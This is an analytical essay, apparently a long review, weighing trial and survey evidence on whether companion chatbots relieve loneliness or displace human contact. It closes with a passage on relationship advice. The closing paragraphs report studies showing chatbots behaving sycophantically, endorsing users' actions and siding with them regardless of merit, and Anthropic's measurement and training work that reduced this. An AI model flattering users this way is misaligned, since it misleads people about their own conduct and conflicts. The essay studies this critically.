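Since only the instructions and a few details of presentation differed, this is good evidence that a caring manner matters, at least over 15 minutes. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in relief could be due to feeling heard. Jessie's users felt 45.8 points more heard than the assistant's users. Among people who used the same chatbot, each extra point of feeling heard was associated with about 0.133 points more relief. Multiplying the two gives about 6.1 points, nearly all of the 6.6-point gap in relief between Jessie and the assistant. How competently people thought the chatbot ran the conversation mattered less.

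The 0.133 is the weak step because the researchers randomly assigned which chatbot each person got, but not how heard each person felt. Someone who cheered up during the chat for some other reason might have rated Jessie more generously afterwards, which would produce the same pattern. App reviews are consistent with the researchers' account but don't prove it. About 22% of Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness also mentioned feeling heard, compared with 6.5% of all its reviews.

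Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist who studies conversation, doubts that chatbots provide what matters. He told Fortune (2026) that people who talk to a chatbot miss the "sense of being known" that they get from talking to a person. He and De Freitas may both be right, because people can feel heard without feeling known. Someone who talks to a kind stranger on a train for 20 minutes can feel heard, and feel better for it, without feeling that the stranger knows them. If lasting loneliness is mainly a lack of people who know you, a chatbot could be very good at making people feel heard and still leave most of their loneliness untouched.

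### Two weeks with a classmate or a chatbot

The trial that paired first-year students with each other is the most direct test of whether the relief lasts. Li (2025) first reported it in a thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* published it in 2026. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. They randomly assigned 296 students to text a fellow student, text a chatbot called Sam or write a sentence a day. All of the students completed the UCLA scale before the study and again on day 15, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

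To make Sam a good friend, the researchers drew on studies of what makes friends supportive and instructed the chatbot to listen, validate feelings and celebrate good news. Students sent about as many messages to Sam as to a human partner, eight to ten a day. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported that after two weeks, loneliness had fallen by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% among those who texted Sam. It also fell by about 2% among those who wrote a daily sentence.

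Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing their sentence. In an interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li compared this to a painkiller because it eased the symptom for a while but left the loneliness unchanged. When the researchers kept the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the students with a human partner carried on, compared with 14% of those chatting with Sam and 3% of those writing sentences.

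De Freitas has objected that the human pairs in the trial had met briefly in person beforehand and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The objection about memory looks weak, because Li told Hepburn that computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had built Sam a memory, so that it could refer back to a barbecue the student had mentioned days earlier. The objection about meeting is stronger. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, also notes the brief face-to-face introduction, which may have built some trust before the texting began. The students had seen their partners and might see them again on campus, so the trial compares a chatbot with a potential friend rather than a complete stranger. A randomly chosen person on the other side of the world might have done less good.

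The meeting doesn't explain why Sam did no better than a sentence a day, though. One reason may be that most of the students, according to Petrova, were not very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement. But the students who texted each other started at the same level of loneliness and did improve.

The researchers also used a language model to rate the empathy in about 2,000 daily conversations. Sam scored higher than the human partners, yet its users ended up no less lonely than the diarists. Students showed less empathy to Sam than to each other. Li suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it, and that nobody feels they matter to a program that needs nothing from them. This is a plausible guess, but the trial doesn't test it, because human partners differed from Sam in many other ways. They could suggest a study group or introduce a student to their flatmates,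 and about a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details.

### How both results can hold

A chatbot matched a human stranger in one experiment and did worse than one in another, and the difference in timing explains most of this. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt right after a chat, while Li and colleagues waited two weeks and used a scale about how lonely people usually feel. A student can feel better after every evening's chat with Sam and still usually feel lonely because they have nobody to sit with at lunch.

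The choice of control condition probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results. In his 2026 review, De Freitas reports that a companion also relieved momentary loneliness more than journaling did when people were measured straight afterwards. In Li's trial, a chatbot did no better than journaling after two weeks. The two kinds of journaling may have differed, but we would expect this pattern if the relief is real but brief.

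The human partner also changes over time in a way the chatbot doesn't. For the first 15 minutes, a stranger is only someone to talk to, and a chatbot can fill that role well. After two weeks of messages, the stranger has become an acquaintance who lives down the corridor and has friends of his own. This gives people a reason to expect more from human contact as the weeks go on.

Sellers can fairly say that momentary relief is worth having, because an hour of loneliness is unpleasant whether or not the next day is any better. De Freitas's experiments support premise 3 well if it means only that a chatbot can make lonely people feel better for a while. If it means that people who use one become less lonely, the case for it depends on longer trials.

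### Three weeks with Replika

Jessie and Sam were research chatbots, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika itself in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and those who finished the study did their activity on more than six days a week. The researchers gave everyone the 20-item UCLA scale four times and analysed data from the 155 who finished.

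The researchers found no significant difference between the Replika and word-game groups in loneliness or in a broader measure of social health, which includes a sense of belonging in one's community. Word games are a sensible comparison because they are also a short, mildly absorbing task on a phone. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only standardised effects of about 0.45 (close to medium) or larger. Replika could have had a small benefit or harm that the trial was unlikely to detect.

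Replika users did differ from the players in one way. After one week and again after two, they were more likely to say that they wanted someone to talk to, or wanted support or company, at that moment. The difference was gone by day 21. A hopeful interpretation is that chatting made people want company, which might lead them to seek out friends. But it may instead have reminded them of something they lacked, and the scale doesn't distinguish between wanting company and going without it.

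The trial also offers evidence on whether users are the best judges of a chatbot's effects on them. The more humanlike people found Replika, the more they tended to report that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21. Yet people who found it more humanlike did not score significantly better on the measure of social health. They may have noticed an improvement too subtle for the questionnaire to detect, or they may have credited Replika with one that had not happened. Participants attributed some degree of mind even to the word games, so people evidently do this easily.

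### Four weeks: what chance decided and what it did not

Two much larger trials lasted four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial could compare kinds of chatbot and conversation, but it couldn't show whether people would have been more or less lonely without one.

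As 404 Media reported, *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of chatbot use* originally said that some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness", but its revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time spent with real people, or the two measures of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. A seller should not cite the trial as evidence that a friendly voice makes people less lonely.

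Critics should be just as careful with the trial's most quoted finding, that people who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, because the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned. A break-up in the second week could make someone both chat more and end the month lonelier. Heavy use might also do harm, or loneliness and heavy use might each increase the other. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot as well.

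### Four weeks with warmer and colder chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how friendly and relationship-seeking a chatbot was. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model, that accompanied such replies, and made five versions of the chatbot by adding or subtracting the pattern in measured amounts. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and personal experiences, and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

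The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the national census, to one of the five versions. For four weeks, participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional and personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Almost nine in ten participants finished. Before and after the four weeks, they answered questions on loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

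People who talked to the warmer chatbots felt better afterwards than those who talked to the colder ones. They also scored about ten points higher, out of 100, on a measure of feeling connected and understood. Both advantages shrank over the month. People's sense of being understood fell every week in all the groups, and it fell faster with the warmer chatbots.

None of this carried over into social health, the score that includes loneliness. The warmer versions improved it by 0.04 standard deviations relative to the colder ones, with a plausible range of −0.02 to 0.10. Even the top of that range is half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that feeling heard by a chatbot leads to lasting relief, because the study was randomized, very large and a month long, and the versions that made people feel more understood hardly changed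 their social health.

Memory had no detectable effect on either score, although users clearly noticed it. This further weakens De Freitas's objection about Sam, because if memory doesn't make a chatbot better for its users' social health, poor memory is unlikely to be why Sam failed.

People who talked about their feelings for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had chatted only once, at the start of the month. Compared with them, people who talked about their feelings had about the same emotional health at the end of the month, and people who talked about politics had slightly better emotional health. So the emotional conversations probably did no harm, but talking about politics might have done more good. The comparison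 with the one-chat group is only suggestive, because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

That is also the main limit on what the trial can show about premise 3, because even people in the coldest group had a chatbot to talk to every weekday. If any regular conversation with a machine reduces loneliness, however stiff its manner, a comparison of warm and cold versions would miss the benefit. But companion companies sell warm chatbots, and their product would be harder to justify if a stiff general-purpose assistant worked as well.

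One longer trial had a more favourable result. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students not given the app. The comparison group had no substitute activity, so the result might be partly due to having any structured daily activity. The stronger connection to the university is more interesting, because an app that steers students towards campus life could reduce loneliness through the people they meet there. That would be a good reason to build one, though it would be a different product from an app meant to be a constant friend.

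### Lonelier people and older people

Few people in these trials resembled the customers whom sellers describe. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of the British public, and most of Li's students were not severely lonely. Companion chatbots may help very lonely people a great deal, with the effect hidden when their results are averaged with everyone else's. Very lonely people may also respond much like the rest, or worse. The trials so far give little reason to choose between these possibilities.

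The hopeful view is most plausible for older people who live alone. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on the trial with Li, told UBC Psychology that students have many chances to meet people, and that companions could be valuable to "more isolated people, such as elderly adults". Someone like Irene, who has no visitors and can't get down the stairs, has no classmates to text.

The direct evidence on older people is thin. The small study of voice assistants for people over 50 who lived alone adds little, because a device that sets timers and plays the radio is very different from a companion chatbot, and some of the relief probably came from video calls with people. De Freitas and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with a chatbot for older patients with serious mental illness, but that program followed fixed rules and the patients used it during the pandemic, so the experiment is weak evidence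 of how a modern companion chatbot would suit a healthy widow.

Research on robot pets offers a rough parallel. Reviews that pooled many studies found no significant reduction in loneliness from robot pets or animal therapy, though some individual studies of older adults had more encouraging results. Mixed results like these are common for new treatments, and later evidence may show a modest benefit for some people or none at all.

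Telephone calls from people are a tougher comparison for chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers rang people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and loneliness fell. The calls took roughly as much time as the chats in the chatbot trials. They cost more than a chatbot, since someone has to pay or train the callers, but they don't require home visits.

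A useful trial would recruit several hundred older people who live alone and are lonely by a standard measure. It would assign some to a companion chatbot, some to regular calls from a person and some to an activity such as listening to audiobooks. After three months, researchers would measure loneliness when nobody had just finished a chat or a call. If the chatbot reduced loneliness more than the audiobooks did, it would be worth offering even if the calls worked better still, because many councils will never pay for enough callers. Until there is such a trial, the case for giving chatbots to isolated older people depends mainly on the momentary relief seen in younger adults.

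### What each design can show about premise 3

The studies differ most in what they set the chatbot against, and that limits the conclusions anyone can draw from them.

| Study | Comparison | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes | Chatbot, human stranger, videos or nothing | A chat eases loneliness straight afterwards | Whether the relief lasts, or whether a person is somewhat better |
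| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Daily chat or a daily questionnaire | The relief recurs each day | Whether another 15-minute activity would do as well |
| Li, two weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or one-sentence diary | Whether students' loneliness falls over a fortnight | How housebound or severely lonely people would fare |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Replika or word games | Whether Replika has a medium or large effect | Whether it has a small one |
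| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Text or voice, and different kinds of conversation | Whether the type of chatbot matters | Whether having a chatbot is better than having none, or whether heavy use does harm |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Warmer or colder chatbots, with or without memory | Whether warmth or memory adds a lasting benefit | Whether even a cold chatbot is better than none |
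| Student wellness app, six weeks, described by De Freitas | App or no app | Whether the app as a whole helps students | Whether the conversation itself made the difference |
| Voice assistants for people over 50, three months | Devices with and without a screen | Whether older people's loneliness falls while they have one | Whether a companion chatbot would help them |

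## Whether chatbots replace human contact over months of use

Premise 4 of the loneliness argument, that companion chatbots do not replace human contact, takes longer to test than premise 3 because friendships usually fade gradually. Someone who turns down an invitation or forgets to return a call may also have several reasons for doing so. In 2026, researchers published surveys that followed chatbot users for about a year, and an experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks. The results suggest that chatbots may replace some human contact, but the effects are small and the surveys can't establish what caused them.

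### Displacement, stimulation and selection

Displacement happens when a user spends time with a chatbot, or confides in it, instead of a person. A man who chats with it at three in the morning, when his friends are asleep, gives up only sleep or television. But if he tells the chatbot about his drinking and then no longer feels the need to tell his brother, the chatbot has replaced that conversation, even if he sees his brother as often as before. A survey that counts hours spent with people would not detect this change.

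Chatbots might also displace human contact more slowly. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that students who get used to undemanding support from a chatbot may find real conversations more uncomfortable and become lonelier as a result. The paper also allows that the chatbot's reassurance may make lonely students less lonely.

Stimulation means that a chatbot leads people back to others, as Replika says its app does. A shy woman might rehearse an invitation with a chatbot and then send it to a colleague. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* cites research on earlier online platforms, which were a "way station" for people who used them to form new relationships but could deepen the withdrawal of people who used them instead of meeting anyone. Unlike a chat room, a companion chatbot has no other people in it, so any stimulation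 depends on what the user does after closing the app.

Selection means that people who are already lonely are more likely to choose chatbots. This alone would make users lonelier than other people, even if chatbots had no effect on them, just as hospital patients are sicker than people at home.

| | Users compared with non-users | When someone uses a chatbot more | When someone stops |
|---|---|---|---|
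| Displacement | Users have less human contact | Contact falls | Contact recovers |
| Stimulation | Users have more human contact | Contact rises | Contact falls, unless new friendships last |
| Selection | Users are lonelier | Loneliness came first and use does not change it | No change |

A single survey can't distinguish displacement from selection, because users would be lonelier than non-users in either case. All three could also be true of different people, in which case an average effect near zero would hide both help and harm.

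### A year of surveys in four countries

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tested both directions. Elizabeth Dunn also worked on the trial that paired first-year students. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the sample was 2,149 adults, half British and the rest American, Canadian or Australian. The researchers surveyed them up to four times over 12 months, asking how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use. This included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people may never have used a companion app.

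People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, as selection predicts. But after people increased their use, they tended to feel more isolated in the next survey, as displacement predicts. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that people find the first result intuitive and that the second is "more surprising and important".

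The second result depends on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. This weighs somewhat against displacement, because people who were losing contact with friends should eventually report less connection. The single question may detect short-lived feelings that the broader measure misses, or its result may be a fluke. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

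They also checked whether upheavals in people's lives could explain the pattern. Break-ups were followed by weaker feelings of connection but not by more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain it. However, something the questionnaire missed, such as the onset of depression, could still have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation.

Some press coverage was much more confident. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) asked whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely and said the answer was "a pretty clear no". But Folk and Dunn's surveys examined whether loneliness changes over months, and even on that question their two measures gave different results. They did not measure how people felt straight after a chat, when experiments have found relief.

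### Character.AI users with few people to talk to

In August 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study of 1,131 Character.AI users by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University. The team asked people why they used the chatbots, how intensely they used them and how many friends and relatives they could talk to about personal matters, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The team also collected chat transcripts donated by 244 users.

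Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI. But just over half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and over 80% of the donated chat sessions were mainly about emotional or social support. So sellers can't dismiss the risk that chatbots replace human contact just because most customers say they came for fun.

Among people with small social networks, intense chatbot use went with lower wellbeing, especially if companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with a chatbot also had lower wellbeing, although confiding in other people usually goes with higher wellbeing. Heavier use had at first seemed to go with higher wellbeing, and people who used the chatbots intensely and were proud of it reported that their lives were going well.

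Displacement could explain the result for people with small networks. Someone with two friends who lets one friendship lapse loses half of their company, while someone with 12 friends loses much less. But selection could also explain it, because among people with few friends, those who are bereaved, ill or depressed may chat the most, and they would have low wellbeing anyway. Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", something that relieves a craving without nourishing anyone. The comparison suggests that users would otherwise have spent time with people, which a single survey can't establish.

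### Character.AI users a year later

In the team's next study, *Living with AI Companions*, which appeared in September, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys measured wellbeing with six questions, one of them about loneliness. Seven more questions measured how intensely people used the chatbots, but only one of these was about time spent. Another, for example, was about how sorry people would be if the chatbots disappeared. In the second survey, the team also asked how much time per day people had spent with others in person over the past week.

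The intensity of people's chatbot use in the first survey was not significantly associated with their wellbeing a year later, once the team accounted for their initial wellbeing and their use at that point. But people who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to continue, and those still using them intensely a year later had slightly lower wellbeing than their initial scores would predict.

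The researchers then estimated how much of this link could be due to people spending less time with others. The calculation has two steps:

1. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person.
2. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had wellbeing 0.14 standard deviations higher.

Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the link that runs through in-person contact: −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024. Judging by how much people's answers varied, that is roughly 0.03 of a point on the seven-point wellbeing scale, too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

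Lower in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing in Zhang and colleagues' figures, although they write that it "mainly explained" the link. The part that did not run through contact was −0.06, out of a total of about −0.08. The −0.06 was not statistically significant, so it might be due to chance, but it is still the larger part of the estimate.

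A more serious problem is that the team measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same survey, and didn't ask about contact at the start. Suppose a man's two closest friends move away in the spring. By the second survey he spends fewer evenings with people, talks to a chatbot more and is less happy. His answers would fit the displacement model, even though he sees fewer people because his friends moved. To rule out cases like his, researchers would have to measure contact at least twice, and preferably three times, to see whether it falls after chatbot use rises. The team did simulate what would happen if people's chatbot use had been different between the two surveys, and the association with wellbeing stayed negative, but this can't show when people's contact with others began to fall.

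The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. People who had started with higher wellbeing or used the chatbots more intensely were less likely to return. If many of the missing people were contented heavy users, the study would make heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but this could not recover the missing answers.

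Even so, Zhang and colleagues raise a point about displacement that is missing from the loneliness argument. When someone talks to a chatbot instead of phoning a friend, the friend loses a conversation too. Under premise 5, users are the best judges of what helps them, but that doesn't make them good judges of what their friends are missing. If displacement were common, people who had never used a chatbot could become lonelier because of it.

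### Two weeks without AI

If a chatbot displaces human contact, people should see more of each other when they stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, released in November. Dora Zhao, the lead author, also worked on both Character.AI studies. Her team randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main assistants and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages from another device.

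Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the one-day group. If the standard deviation is 10, that is about one point on the 20-item UCLA scale, the same as changing one answer by one step, for example from "sometimes" to "rarely". About 54 in every 100 people in the two-week group would end up less lonely than the average person in the one-day group, compared with 50 if stopping made no difference. Chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred.

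The two-week group also saw people in person more often and felt more supported. In daily reports, the gap between the groups in time spent socialising grew over the fortnight, while both spent about the same time working. About 42% of the two-week group described an improvement in their social lives, a similar share noticed little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed results. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT.

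Giving up AI had no detectable effect on mood or general wellbeing. The results of the chatbot trials were almost the reverse, in that people often felt better after a chat but were no less lonely weeks later. Seeing more people might make someone less lonely without making them happier within two weeks, since company can be tiring as well as pleasant.

The random assignment makes this the best evidence of displacement so far, although it has some weaknesses:

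- **Expectations:** Participants knew which group they were in. People who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to become more sociable, and answer accordingly.
- **Payment:** People in the two-week group earned $80 for complying, while those in the one-day group earned less than $6. The extra money might have improved some people's answers or paid for a few evenings out.
- **Dropout:** About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The results were similar when the team adjusted for this.

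At a follow-up two weeks after the experiment ended, when participants could use AI again, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. Perhaps people kept up the habit of asking each other for help. But fewer people answered the follow-up, so the apparent growth in the effect may be due to chance.

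Companion companies could fairly object that the experiment was not about their products. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only about 3% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When these people stopped using ChatGPT, they lost a source of recipes and draft emails, and asking a person for such help is a natural way to start a conversation. Someone who gives up a companion chatbot loses a confidant, which might send them back to friends even more strongly because the chatbot was a more direct substitute for them. But if they have no friends to go back to, they might end up lonelier.

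Researchers could directly test whether chatbots replace human contact by paying users of Replika or Character.AI to stop for a few weeks, but the trial would be hard to run well. Zhao and colleagues included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The most devoted companion users would probably refuse, so the trial would leave out the people most important to study.

### Better than nothing

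Defenders of companion chatbots can accept everything so far and still argue that a chatbot is better than nothing for someone with no company. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* makes this argument in medical terms. Doctors can diagnose loneliness and counsel patients about it, but they "cannot prescribe social connection", whereas a chatbot is available immediately. *Tool or Companion?* opposes presenting chatbots as companions at all, but accepts that chatbots could offer lonely people some support until they get proper help.

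The defence works well for Irene, the housebound woman with no visitors, because she has no human contact for a chatbot to replace. But most people with small social networks have a few contacts. A man who sees two friends once a month could lose that time with them, and the worrying result from the August study was about people like him.

Having no one to talk to may also be temporary. *A bridge, not a destination* analyses comments under YouTube videos about AI therapy. Some commenters feared that AI would work just well enough to stop people looking for something better. Loneliness pushes people to accept invitations they would otherwise turn down.

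To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose regular chats lower a man's loneliness by 2 points on the 20-item scale, and making a close friend would lower it by 10. Without the chatbot, he has a 30% chance of making such a friend this year. If the chatbot makes his evenings bearable enough that the chance falls to 20%, he loses an average of 1 point of relief (10% of 10) and is still better off with the chatbot. If the chance falls to 5%, he loses 2.5 points and would have been better off without it. Irene's chance of making a close friend is close to zero with or without the chatbot, so the chatbot can't reduce it much.

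No study has measured how much using a chatbot changes a person's chance of making a friend. The three-week Replika trial is slightly reassuring, because chatting didn't seem to reduce users' desire for human company.

The defence also assumes that lonely people have no alternative to a chatbot. In England, doctors can refer patients to link workers, who help people find local groups and activities.

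### Whether companions make social inequality worse

Zhang Qiyang and her two co-authors in Singapore, who were not involved in the Character.AI studies, argue most directly against the idea that a chatbot is "better than nothing". SmarterArticles describes their fear that isolated people who make a chatbot their whole social life will suffer "social deskilling". They would get less practice with other people and gradually become worse at dealing with them, which would make human company harder to find and the chatbot more appealing. The paper also borrows a model from safety science in which harm happens when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up, and an isolated user already lacks the layer that friends provide.

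Early research on internet use found a similar pattern. In 1998, a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut found that people who had recently gone online became slightly lonelier and more depressed. By 2002, most of those effects had faded in the same households. But in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support. Kraut's team called this a "rich-get-richer" model. Kraut also co-authored both Character.AI studies and the experiment in which people gave up AI.

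Defenders of chatbots can reply that the internet's early harm mostly disappeared as people got used to it, so any early harm from chatbots may fade too. They can also argue that a technology may increase inequality without harming anyone. If chatbots improve well-connected people's lives by 3 points and isolated people's lives by 1, the gap grows but everyone gains, and denying isolated people their 1 point for the sake of equality would be odd. The Singapore argument counts against "better than nothing" only if isolated people end up worse off than they would have been without a chatbot. Deskilling would have that effect, but the paper is a framework built on earlier studies and doesn't claim to settle cause and effect.

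*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users tended to report higher wellbeing, with the strongest association among the loneliest. This seems to contradict the August study of Character.AI users, but the Japanese study grouped people by how lonely they felt, while the Character.AI study counted the people they could talk to. Someone with many relatives but no confidant could be among the loneliest in the first study and still have a large network in the second. Differences between the apps or the countries might also explain the results, and neither study shows what caused its users' wellbeing.

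Sahandi and Banks surveyed adults who talk to AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who felt intimately bonded with it. People who felt closer to their AI reported more of a sense of care and belonging, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. If close bonds with AI commonly drove out human friends, we might expect the most bonded users to be much lonelier than the rest, and if those bonds were a good substitute for friends, these users should be much less lonely.

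### Who benefits and who does not

People with an active social life seem to be at little risk if a chatbot replaces some of their human contact. In the August study, intense use was associated with lower wellbeing mainly among users with small social circles, and people with many friends can miss an evening with one of them without becoming isolated. They also need the chatbot less, so relieving loneliness is a weak justification for selling it to them.

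People like Irene, who have no company and no realistic prospect of any, have the most to gain from even brief relief. The hardest cases are people with a few contacts and a fair chance of making more, such as a 22-year-old who has just moved to a new city. A chatbot might help him through a bad month, or it might make it easier to stay in on a night when he would have met someone. The evidence is most concerning if he uses the chatbot mainly for companionship and talks to it instead of the two people he already knows. The number of hours he spends on it may be less informative. In the experiment with ChatGPT users, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the time they spent on it each day made no difference.

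Companies have little commercial reason to protect users whose chatbots are replacing human contact. Uğuz (2026) argues in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* that isolated and grieving people make ideal customers because they are quicker to form intense attachments and to rely too much on the product. If so, a company that measures success by time spent in the app could mistake this replacement for customer satisfaction.

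Zhang and colleagues suggest designing companions that join in conversations and activities with a user's friends or family instead of competing with them. A company could also test whether its existing product displaces human contact by randomly assigning some new users to a version that encourages them to contact people they know, then asking both groups three months later how often they see other people.

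## Relationship advice as a reason for companion chatbots

Companies also say that companion chatbots improve users' relationships with other people. This reason applies even to users who aren't lonely. If the claim is true, it also answers much of the worry that chatbots replace human company, because a man who makes up with his brother with a chatbot's help regains some of that company.

### Three claims under one name

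Sellers make three claims: that a chatbot gives good advice about a partner, friend or boss, that it is a safe place to rehearse a hard conversation, and that it encourages users to connect with other people. Zuckerberg combined the first two when he told Patel that people already used Meta AI for "talking through difficult conversations they need to have". His examples were a user who has a problem with a girlfriend and one who must confront a boss. Such users may want advice on whether to raise the matter, or may only want to practise what to say.

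Kuyda's claims are mostly about what companies could build. In a TED talk described in Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship*, she imagined an AI that would help mediate an argument with a partner and suggest contacting a friend the user had neglected for weeks. She also told of a widower whose Replika gave him the confidence to start dating, and a student with social anxiety who became more confident by using the app. Replika's chief executive, Klochko (2026), writes in *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life* that the updated product "nudges you to reach out when it matters".

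In a survey of American singles, nearly half of those under 30 had asked AI about a relationship at least once. But such requests are a small part of how people use general-purpose assistants. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, about 6% of a large sample of conversations with Claude were requests for personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, which is less than 1% of the sample.

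The case for advice has three premises: the advice is sound, people follow it, and their relationships improve as a result. Rehearsal and nudging could help even if the advice were poor, so they need separate evidence.

### Whether the advice is sound

Advice that does no harm may still be poor. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o, most of them about their health, career or relationships. A second program screened every message before participants saw it. The researchers reviewed the messages it flagged and found that only 0.09% of all messages potentially contained harmful advice. To train the program, they had asked licensed professionals, including relationship counsellors, to rate examples of advice for harm. The professionals showed only slight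 to fair agreement, and they would probably find it even harder to agree on which advice is good.

A chatbot's advice may also be unsound because of sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and flatter the user regardless of merit. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On about 3,000 open-ended requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

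The Reddit result is weaker evidence of a bias towards the user than it looks. The team chose only posts where readers had judged against the writer, so any disagreement with the readers had to favour the writer, and a model choosing verdicts at random would have sided with the writer half the time. The result for ordinary requests is better evidence of this bias. Cheng and colleagues also checked the Reddit finding against other people's judgments and got similar results.

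It is also debatable how often an adviser should agree. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a critical letter in *Science*, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, among other things. This matters for companion chatbots because we expect a friend to take our side more often than a judge would, though a good friend will also sometimes tell us that we behaved badly.

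Companies have since replaced most of the models in that study, and training can reduce the problem. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used an automatic classifier to examine conversations from March and April 2026. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance but in 25% of those about relationships. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* quotes one common pattern, in which Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Anthropic then used these findings in training, and a newer version, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance. But Claude is a general-purpose assistant, and a company that markets its chatbot as a devoted friend may be less eager to make it disagree with users.

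### How flattery affects a conflict

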